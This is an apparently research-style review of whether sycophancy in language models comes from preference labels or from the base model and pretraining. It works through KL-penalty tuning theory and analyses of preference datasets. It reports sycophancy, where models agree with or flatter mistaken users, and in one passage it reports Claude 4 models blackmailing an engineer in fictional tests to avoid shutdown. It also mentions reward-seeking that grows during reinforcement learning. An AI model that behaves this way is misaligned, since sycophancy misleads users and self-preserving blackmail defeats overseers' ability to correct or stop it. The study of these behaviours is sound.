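# Can a different base model or pretraining corpus remove behaviours learned from preference data?

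## Where a model's behaviour can come from, and what the claim says

Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first train a neural network to predict text, then tune it to answer questions as an assistant. Part of the tuning uses preference data, which consists of sets of answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. Assistants trained this way also pick up habits their developers did not want. The best studied is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or doubt.

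In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic documented sycophancy in five leading assistants. They judged it "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses", since raters sometimes chose a flattering answer over a correct one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that later papers widely repeated this explanation without testing it against the earlier stages of training. It is easy to infer that if sycophancy comes from preference data, a different base model (the network after pretraining and before any tuning as an assistant) or different pretraining text will not remove it, but this inference treats several separate questions as one.

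Agreeing with a user is not in itself sycophantic, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as the average rate at which a model endorses the user's stance on prompts where that stance is false. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, where a model drops a correct and verifiable answer under pressure, from opinion sycophancy, where no single answer is correct and some tailoring may be legitimate.

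Praise and agreement are also separate behaviours, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a model can show either without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) test for sycophantic agreement only where the model answers a neutral prompt correctly, to avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy. A different base model could well change one of these behaviours without changing another.

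### One prompt through the stages

Suppose a user writes, "Since Sydney is the capital of Australia, how far is the capital from Melbourne?" A good answer first says that the capital is Canberra, while a sycophantic one gives the distance to Sydney without correcting the error.

In pretraining, the network processes an enormous corpus and adjusts its weights to make each actual next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining. The resulting base model only continues text. After the Melbourne question, it might produce a forum reply that corrects the user, a reply that doesn't, or three more geography questions. (Yang and colleagues had to filter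 out base-model outputs that invented new questions.) Both the correction and the compliant answer therefore have some probability before anyone has labelled anything.

The boundary of this stage is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues follow the main run with "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, which include instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for the later stages. A model released as a base model may therefore have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text.

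The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the network to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, says this teaches the model to produce answers in the right form. The model now responds to the Melbourne question instead of continuing it. Whether it mentions Canberra depends on how the example answers treat mistaken users and on what the model carries over from pretraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Nathan Lambert, in the slides for his course on learning from human feedback, judges that synthetic data has "largely won" at this stage.

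Preference tuning then makes preferred answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the standard pipeline. The SFT model writes several answers to the Melbourne question, and a labeller ranks them. Developers train a reward model on many such rankings so that it can score any answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those with high scores. A KL penalty, whose strength is set by the coefficient β, penalizes departures from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model and learns directly from labelled pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ideally, either method produces the reference model with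 its probabilities shifted towards the answers labellers preferred, so if they liked the breezy answer about Sydney, that answer becomes more common.

Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program compares the output with a reference answer or runs tests on code. If the reference answer were "Canberra", the checker would reward the correction even if it sounded rude. But the usual tasks are mathematics, code and precise instructions, which seldom involve a mistaken user. *What Broke & Why* adds that projects built around such rewards often skip preference tuning.

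Commercial training is less orderly than this sequence. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning that uses many reward signals at once, covering correctness, safety, adherence to its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answers. A pipeline like that may have no separate preference stage to which a behaviour could be traced.

### Three senses of "originates in preference data"

Someone who says that sycophancy originates in preference data may mean any of these:

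- Reward: the labels favour the behaviour. Where two answers differ in it, the labeller tends to pick the one that shows it.
- Timing: the behaviour first appears, or grows, during preference tuning.
- Dependence: the behaviour would be absent if the labels had been different and everything else the same.

A researcher can check whether the preference data rewards a behaviour by reading the pairs, when the behaviour appeared by comparing checkpoints, and whether it depends on the preference labels by training again with different ones. The answers don't always match.

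In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 factual questions it could answer, then had the user push back ("That's wrong! Try again."). The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, so the timing suggests that the behaviour comes from the preference stage. Yet the preference pairs contain little of it. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of preferred answers and 6.41% of rejected ones, so if anything the pairs slightly discourage agreement. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports that judges and internal probes found almost no sycophantic signal in the Olmo 3 pairs.

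Sycophancy still depends on the preference data. In one half of the dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, while training on it with the labels swapped produced 0.6%. Blank and colleagues' explanation is that the model in training learns the difference between the two models that wrote the answers, and the large one gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Swapping the labels helps diagnose the cause but is hardly a remedy, since it trains a model to prefer the answers of a much weaker one.

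Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern. They identified a direction in each model's internal activations associated with sycophantic answers. In all three model families they studied, preferred answers lay further along this direction than rejected ones, so by that measure the labels favour sycophancy. But in two of the families, preference tuning lowered the rate at which models gave up correct answers under pressure, from 53.4% to 48.0% in SmolLM3 and from 50.9% to 45.1% in Tülu 3. The direction is an indirect measure derived from multiple-choice questions about opinions, so it is weaker evidence of what the labels reward than reading the pairs would be.

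A behaviour can first appear at one training stage but come from another. Much SFT data comes from models that have been through preference tuning, a limitation Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so a behaviour that appears at SFT may come from the preference labels used to train an earlier model. Tuning may also bring out a behaviour learned in pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies human-like reasoning errors in models. Its causal diagram shows a latent bias, formed mainly in pretraining, as a cause of the bias observed in tests after tuning.

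### Who does the preferring

Many preference datasets now contain no human judgement, although the popular explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to agree because human raters enjoy agreement. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build such data, describes a shift from human labellers to AI judges, and *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) attributes the shift to the cost of human annotation. Researchers have found that AI judges favour long answers and output from their own model family, and are sensitive to the order in which answers are presented. However, the shift is incomplete. Lambert notes that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

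The Olmo 3 pairs show how broadly the term "preference" can be used. Blank and colleagues describe 125,000 pairs labelled by a rule that the bigger model's answer wins, another 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Experiments on this data can teach us a lot about preference tuning, but very little about whether human raters like flattery.

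AI judges can also introduce agreement pressure on their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model against them. It scored 2.95 percentage points higher on inappropriate agreement than a copy trained on criteria that played down the same values. They had searched for values likely to produce the effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often developers cause it by accident.

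### Four ways to change the base model

"A different base model" usually means one from a different family, such as Gemma instead of Llama. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) made this swap with reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, and found that the two families scored value-laden words differently even when the preference data was identical. Changing the family changes the corpus, the details of the network and the training recipe all at once, so the comparison can show that something about the base matters but not which of these is responsible.

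Architecture is a narrower term that refers only to the network's layout. Itzhak and colleagues compare OLMo-7B with T5-11B, which differ in size and corpus as well as layout (T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output). Isolating the effect of architecture would require training two models with different layouts on the same text.

Size is easier to study because developers release model families in several sizes. Across 56 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, De Marez and colleagues found that size was the main influence on factual sycophancy. Tuning usually made large models more robust but could make small ones less robust. However, the tuned models were vendors' finished products, so the comparison does not hold preference data constant.

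The last possibility is to change the corpus, by choosing other text or filtering out some of it. This change most directly tests whether a behaviour comes from pretraining, but it is expensive. Itzhak and colleagues dismiss pretraining one model on several corpora as "costly and unrealistic" for their purposes. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days for pretraining, including midtraining, and about 9 days for everything after that, at an estimated total cost of $2.75 million. A cheaper substitute is to train an existing base model on extra documents. Anthropic researchers found in 2026 that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they saw in midtraining. However, the effects of the old text stay in the weights, so adding documents is not equivalent to changing the corpus.

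### The strong form and the weak form

The strong claim is that no change to the base model's family, architecture, size or pretraining corpus removes the behaviour while the preference data stay the same. The weaker claim is that such changes alter the level of the behaviour, but tuning on the same preference data still pushes it in the same direction.

A single base model that lacks the behaviour after the same tuning would refute the strong form, provided the model still works as an assistant. A model that can't understand the user's claim doesn't count. Refuting the weak form would take a base model in which the same data leave the behaviour unchanged or reduce it.

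*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) implies something close to the strong form of the claim. It calls sycophancy "not a fixable bug but a structural feature of positive-preference training". It argues that a choice between two answers compresses a rater's full judgement into one bit, and that agreement with the user survives the compression because it correlates with perceived quality. If so, the problem comes from the preference signal, whichever base model is used. But the paper relies for its mechanism on Shapira and colleagues, in whose analysis the size of the effect depends on the base model. If the starting model is almost certain to correct the user, for example by answering "Canberra" whatever the user believes, tuning on mildly biased labels has very little to amplify.

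"The same preference data" is also ambiguous. In the classic pipeline, labellers compare answers written by the SFT model, so a new base model produces new answers. An experimenter can either keep the old pairs and train the new model on text it might never have written, or keep the labelling rule and accept different pairs. Even identical pairs don't guarantee an identical reward model, because developers build reward models from language models, and Christian and colleagues' result shows that the starting language model affects the resulting reward model.

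### Origin, removal and where to spend the effort

Knowing where a behaviour came from would not settle what removes it. That depends on what would happen under a given intervention, which need not come at the stage where the behaviour began.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example other than sycophancy. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to pretraining, because the safety training had not covered such situations and the models fell back on expectations about AI absorbed from earlier text. Adding documents about the company's principles and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, better example answers cut average misbehaviour across three such tests from 22% to about 3%. So changing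 either the documents or the example answers reduced a behaviour attributed largely to pretraining. Conversely, it is at least possible that a better-informed base model would weaken a sycophantic bias that is present in the preference labels.

The current diagnoses suggest different remedies. Yang and colleagues want mitigation to begin with the selection of pretraining and instruction data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would recruit more representative annotators and rebalance the preference data, so that pressure to agree is not concentrated where users are wrong. Blank and colleagues would take preferred and rejected answers from models of similar sycophancy. Filtering a corpus to cure sycophancy wastes months if the strong form of the claim is true, but if it is false, a laboratory could relabel everything and still miss a fix that was available earlier in training. On the Olmo 3 figures,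 a developer can repeat all of post-training in under a fifth of the time that pretraining takes, so it makes sense to experiment first with the labels and instruction data, even for a behaviour that began in the corpus.

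## Theory: how preference tuning combines the base model with the reward

When developers tune with a KL penalty, a simple formula describes how the base model's behaviour combines with the preferences recorded in the labels. The formula assumes an idealised process in which training continues until no further gain is possible. Real training differs from this in several ways, some of which increase the base model's influence and some of which reduce it.

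### The ideal solution

Take a single prompt. The reference model gives every possible answer some probability, and the reward model gives every answer a score. Tuning searches for new probabilities that make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(tuned probability / reference probability) over the answers the tuned model writes. It equals zero when the two models match and is positive otherwise.

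To find the best probabilities, build a target distribution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide everything by a constant Z so that the results add up to one. Some algebra turns the quantity above into:

β × log Z − β × (KL divergence from the target)

Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, so the most that tuning can do is bring the remaining divergence to zero by matching the target. The ideal result is therefore:

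tuned probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Now compare two answers to the Melbourne question from the previous section, one that goes along with Sydney as the capital and one that corrects it. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives:

tuned log-odds of agreeing = reference log-odds of agreeing + reward gap/β

The log-odds of a behaviour are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence. The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. A new base model changes the reference log-odds, the labels determine the reward gap, and the developer chooses β.

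Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers one to the other. A gap of 1 means that labellers choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.4 means 60%. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by the labellers' odds of preferring it, which are 1.5 for a 60/40 preference. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 ten times, a total factor of about 58. A reference model that agreed 5% of the time would then agree 75% of the time, although the labellers only mildly preferred agreement.

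### What β does to a good starting point

Suppose the reward gap is 1 in favour of agreeing. The table gives the tuned rate of agreement for invented reference models.

| Reference rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% | over 99% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |

At β = 0.5, using a better base model to lower the reference rate from 20% to 1% reduces the tuned rate from 65% to 7%, which many developers would consider nearly solving the problem. At β = 0.2, the same improvement leaves a model that still agrees with mistaken users more than half the time. A tuned rate of 5% would require a reference rate of about 0.7% at β = 0.5, one in 2,800 at β = 0.2 and one in 420,000 at β = 0.1.

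The strong claim, that no change of base removes the behaviour, becomes closer to true as β shrinks. If the gap is positive, however small, a low enough β makes agreement almost certain from any starting rate above zero. Only a reference probability of exactly zero is certain to remove the behaviour, and standard language models never assign zero to any string of tokens. The weak claim seems even better supported, because the same labels add the same amount to the log-odds whatever the base.

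Blank and colleagues found that abandoned answers in Olmo 3 rose from 12% to 32%, a shift of about 1.2 in log-odds, which is close to the β = 1 column. The same shift would raise a reference rate of 1% to only 3.4%. This conversion is rough, because the formula applies to each prompt separately and those rates are averages over many prompts. But it suggests that the extreme columns are a poor guide to at least one real pipeline, where starting from a much less sycophantic model could have left little sycophancy after tuning.

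### When the push itself depends on the base

The calculation above treats agreement as a single answer with a single reward. In reality there are many ways to agree and many ways to correct, and labellers like some of them much more than others. Shapira and colleagues handle this in general form. (In their paper β stands for the reciprocal of the penalty coefficient, so a larger β there means stronger tuning.)

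Their main theorem gives the change in any behaviour as a covariance: tuning raises the behaviour exactly when, among answers drawn from the base policy, it goes together with high values of exp(reward/β). "Base policy" in their paper means the model from which tuning starts, so in the usual pipeline it is the SFT model. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the result is easier to read. Let p be the reference rate of agreement. Average exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers the reference model writes, and call the result the agreement weight. Do the same for its correcting answers to get the correction weight. Then:

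change in agreement rate = p × (1 − p) × (agreement weight − correction weight) ÷ Z

Agreement rises if its weight is larger than the correction weight. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, so in Shapira and colleagues' analysis, tuning has little to amplify in a confident model. However, confidence limits the change only when it is large relative to the strength of tuning. In the table, a reference model that agrees 1% of the time has p × (1 − p) of just under 0.01, yet at β = 0.2 it ends up agreeing 60% of the time, because the agreement weight is 148 times the correction weight.

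Under gentle tuning (a large β), comparing the weights reduces to comparing average rewards, so agreement rises if agreeing answers receive more reward on average than correcting ones. Under strong tuning (a small β), the answers with the highest rewards dominate, and they can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a small construction, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer receives a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections receive 0 and the other 5%, which are tactful and well explained, receive 3. Agreement then has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.15. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, tuning at β = 1 raises agreement to 26%, but tuning at β = 0.5 lowers it to 8% because the tactful, well-explained corrections become much more common.

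This is a problem for the weak claim as well as the strong one. Suppose a second base model never writes tactful corrections, and the reward for each answer is unchanged. All its corrections then get a reward of 0, and tuning at β = 0.5 raises its rate of sycophantic answers from 20% to 65%. The two models start at the same rate, but one ends up far more sycophantic and the other far less, because they differ in how well they can disagree. A base model could therefore help by producing good corrections for tuning to reinforce, even if it agreed with users just as often at the start.

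Averaging over prompts can also change the direction. Suppose labellers favour agreement by 1 on half the prompts, perhaps because they share the misconception, and favour correction by 1 on the other half. With β = 0.5, tuning raises the average agreement rate of a reference model that agrees 20% of the time on every prompt to 34%. Another reference model also averages 20%, but it agrees 1% of the time where labellers favour agreement and 39% where they favour correction. The same tuning lowers its average to about 7%. The weak claim therefore fails for the behaviour as a whole, even though it holds on every prompt.

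### From labels to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in mean reward back to the labels. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create a gap between the two groups. If labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the gap equals the average log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer, taken over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy.

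How often the agreeing answer won is not enough to predict what a reward model will learn, because the average log-odds can have a different sign from the majority of votes. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so gentle tuning would reduce agreement.

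Labellers' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the gap can then have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues calculate how strong a labeller bias would guarantee the right sign. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, their bound guarantees a positive gap only when the bias exceeds 0.22 in log-odds (roughly a 55.5% preference for agreement).

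They conjecture that the bias has two sources. Some raters may choose supportive answers out of tact, while a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer agreement because it looks correct. The second source should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, so having someone else label them should produce rewards that favour sycophancy less. They did not test this.

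They conclude that tuning "can amplify but does not create these biases", which must come from the learned reward. This is a fair claim about rewards, but it doesn't show that the base model is irrelevant, because all these averages are taken over the base model's answers.

### Measured gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test set. In each prompt, the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's reply. The researchers generated 128 answers per prompt, half with instructions to support the user's stance and half with instructions to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

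On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers earned a higher reward on average. The share was similar across the three reward models, so using a larger one did not help. These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so any overall rise in sycophancy has to come from the minority where they favoured agreement. The averaging problem above therefore matters in practice, because the outcome depends on how a base model behaves on that minority.

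The researchers then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which involves no training and in which an SFT model generates N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. The same SFT model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

The starting model's role is easier to see in best-of-N sampling, which can only pick from answers that the model has written. If a model agrees with the user 1% of the time and the reward model always scores agreement higher, sampling 16 answers yields an agreeing one about 15% of the time, and sampling 64 yields one about 47% of the time.

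Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the scoring experiment. They used different instructions to elicit the two kinds of answer, so the answers may also differ in tone, length or confidence, and part of the score gap may arise because encouraging prose scores higher. The theory is about answers the model would write without such instructions, and these may differ from the ones scored. The best-of-N test is somewhat reassuring because it used a different model's uninstructed answers and the predicted direction was correct.

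### A correction that hands control back to the base

If labels favour agreement, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops tuning from raising agreement above its reference rate on a given prompt: β × log(agreement weight ÷ correction weight), or zero if that is negative. In the simple worked example, the penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the reward gap. Of all the tuned models that keep agreement at or below its reference rate, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model ordinary tuning would have produced.

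With this penalty, the reference models that agreed 20%, 5% and 1% of the time would stay at those rates for any β. Sycophancy would then depend entirely on the base model and SFT. Improving the base model therefore helps most once the reward is fixed, because tuning no longer overwrites the lower starting rate.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false premise, because a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, including by omission or framing, and tuning against an imperfect detector tends to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

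### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formula holds the reward fixed while the base changes, but a new base can also mean a different reward model, as Christian and colleagues' result implies. If a new base halved the reward gap from 1 to 0.5, tuning at β = 0.2 would raise a behaviour's rate from 5% in the reference model to 39%, instead of 89%. A new base could equally widen the gap. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the starting point by tuning several bases with the same reward model, but a laboratory that changes its base throughout the pipeline changes both the reference model and the reward.

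Training also stops long before it reaches the ideal solution, which gives the starting point more influence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on checkable answers and derives how much an answer's probability changes at each step. The change is the answer's current probability multiplied by a factor that reflects how training treats that answer and related ones, plus noise. If that factor were just the answer's reward relative to the average, log-odds would rise by the same amount at every step, and the number of steps would play the role of 1/β. Stopping early would then resemble using a larger β. A model that starts at 1% agreement needs its log-odds to rise by 3.2 to reach 20%, where another model might start.

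In the paper's actual equation, the second factor also weights related answers by their current probability, so a rare behaviour can grow more slowly than this simple picture implies. Sampling can also hold it back, because reinforcement learning rewards only what the model writes. A behaviour with a probability of 0.01% has a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 answers, though the ideal formula would still amplify it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this kind of process as "rich-get-richer", meaning that the behaviours most common at the start gain most.

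*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reasoning about how to obtain reward, as opposed to behaviour that happens to earn it. Lowering this trait's starting probability makes it less likely to dominate, but enough extra diversity in the training tasks restores its dominance. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. This trade-off has the same structure as the one between reference log-odds and reward gap/β, where tuning needs to add only another 2.3 in log-odds to offset dividing a small starting probability by ten.

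In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues describe Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and test it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. If it extends to preference tuning, it could separate the starting model's contribution from the reward's in a single run. However, traits that spread in one pipeline may not spread in another. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported that reward-seeking grew during reinforcement learning, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce this growth on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* The base model is one of several possible reasons, since the training differed too.

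DPO has the same ideal solution, but it rearranges the formula so that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If labellers chose the agreeing answer 73% of the time for a given pair, the best fit would shift the log-odds between those two answers by 1/β, as before.

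But most datasets give each pair a single label, which amounts to a 100% preference. No finite shift can match that, so the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data as well as on β, so the table's β columns are no longer a reliable guide.

DPO also trains only on the pairs it is given. For any other answer, the result depends on how the network generalises, which the formula doesn't cover. The pairs may change how often the model agrees even when few of them contain agreement, as Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels showed. If the preferred answers include agreeing ones that a new base would hardly ever write, DPO still raises their relative probability. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers would probably never encounter them, so a behaviour absent from the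 new base is more likely to stay absent than under DPO on answers from another source.

Finally, because the reference model is usually the SFT model, a new corpus affects the formula only through differences that remain after SFT. If the SFT examples train every base model to respond to mistaken users in the same way, the reference rates will converge and changing the base will have little effect, even with a large β. If the examples rarely include mistaken users, more of the difference between bases should remain. Measuring sycophancy only in the raw base model may therefore give the wrong starting point for preference tuning.

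### The argument from data volume

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a different theory, in which the corpus has much more influence. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that pretraining outweighs later tuning because it involves vastly more data. When a tuned model is trained further, it tends to return towards its pretrained behaviour, an effect they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of text. A model that predicts a dataset well can encode it in fewer bits, so how tightly the model compresses a dataset measures how well it retains it. Suppose a model has compressed a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together, and then has to accommodate a little new data. Compression of both older datasets gets worse, but Ji and colleagues prove that it worsens faster for the smaller one, roughly in proportion to the ratio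 of their sizes. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data worsens on the order of 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs in series, where most of the stretch occurs in the weaker spring.

The proof assumes that the probabilities of different texts in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts account for much of the total probability. Ji and colleagues name this as their main theoretical limitation. A bigger problem here is that the theorem concerns a model fitted to all the data jointly, whereas developers train in sequence, with preference data near the end, and can repeat or weight that data as heavily as they like. In the KL-penalty formula, corpus size matters only through the probabilities it leaves in the reference model, and a small β can override those however large the corpus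 was.

Their experiments use supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not preferences. To test for resistance to tuning, they saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama models on three datasets. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones, and later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and almost 0.1. This may mean that the model returns more readily to its earlier state, but the two directions used different text, and the earlier checkpoints' text may be easier to predict.

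To test whether models tend to return to their pretrained state, Ji and colleagues trained them on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favourable film reviews in one task, safe answers in another) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began, then levelled off. The initial drop grew steeper as Qwen models increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as TinyLlama's pretraining increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. These results are suggestive, but training on unsafe answers teaches a model to be unsafe whether or not it also tends to return to its pretrained state. Further training on unrelated text would separate the two explanations better. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken safety training, which fits their account.

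Elasticity, if real, is compatible with the claim that a new base leaves a preference-trained behaviour in place, because repeating the same preference tuning would still push the new model in a similar way. Elasticity predicts that if developers then train the model on something else, the sycophancy added by preference tuning should fade and the model should drift back towards the rate its pretraining favoured. A base that corrects mistaken users would therefore help more if training continues after the preference stage than if it ends there. Ji and colleagues regard cleaning the pretraining data as an effective but not cost-effective way to make a model's final behaviour easier to shape.

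## Analyses of preference datasets: which behaviours the labels reward

If human feedback teaches models to be sycophantic, the labels should favour answers that agree with the user. To check this, researchers take a large sample of labelled pairs, score both answers in each pair for agreement (usually with a language model), and test whether labellers tended to prefer the answer that agreed more.

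A simple count of the answers labellers preferred can mislead about why they preferred them. An answer that agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital may also be shorter, warmer or more confident than one that corrects the user, and labellers may have chosen it for any of those reasons. Researchers can control for the other features in a regression, compare groups of similar pairs, or rewrite an answer so that only one feature changes.

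### The original evidence

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or better written. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. On new pairs, it predicted the crowdworker's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features probably left out little that a model could learn from these labels.

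No single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one. Truthful responses were also preferred more often. Even a preference this slight can matter a lot when the KL penalty weight β is small. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy raises a 5% rate of agreement with the user to 37%.

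However, the regression did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's beliefs, whether or not they were correct, and the regression estimated one average effect across all pairs. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps only partly, because labellers might reward agreement with correct users and be indifferent to it otherwise.

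Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which every user held one of 266 misconceptions. They had a model argue for each misconception as persuasively as it could and kept the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these arguments above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections were stock sentences such as "I don't think that's right." Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive arguments, but on the hardest of eight levels of misconception, the persuasive argument still scored higher 45% of the time.

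Five crowdworkers then judged each pairing of a persuasive falsehood with an explained correction. They also tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not allowed to look anything up and were not the people who held the mistaken belief, so the experiment tests whether people can spot a well-argued falsehood more than whether they enjoy agreement. If labellers reward sycophancy because they can't tell that it is wrong, giving them time and a search engine might help more than telling them to resist flattery.

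### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at whether labellers still favour agreement when the user is wrong. They graded 41,783 instances, each containing at least one claim by the user, from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is an open platform where users vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment, designed to capture diverse values, has annotators from five countries choose among four answers.

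The grader, a Gemini model, scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and classified the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The researchers then calculated a margin: the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this margin for all claims and for some of the groups they report.

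| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

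In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong where users are right about a fact and weak where they make an invalid moral claim. Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in this dataset may therefore come from cases where agreeing was correct.

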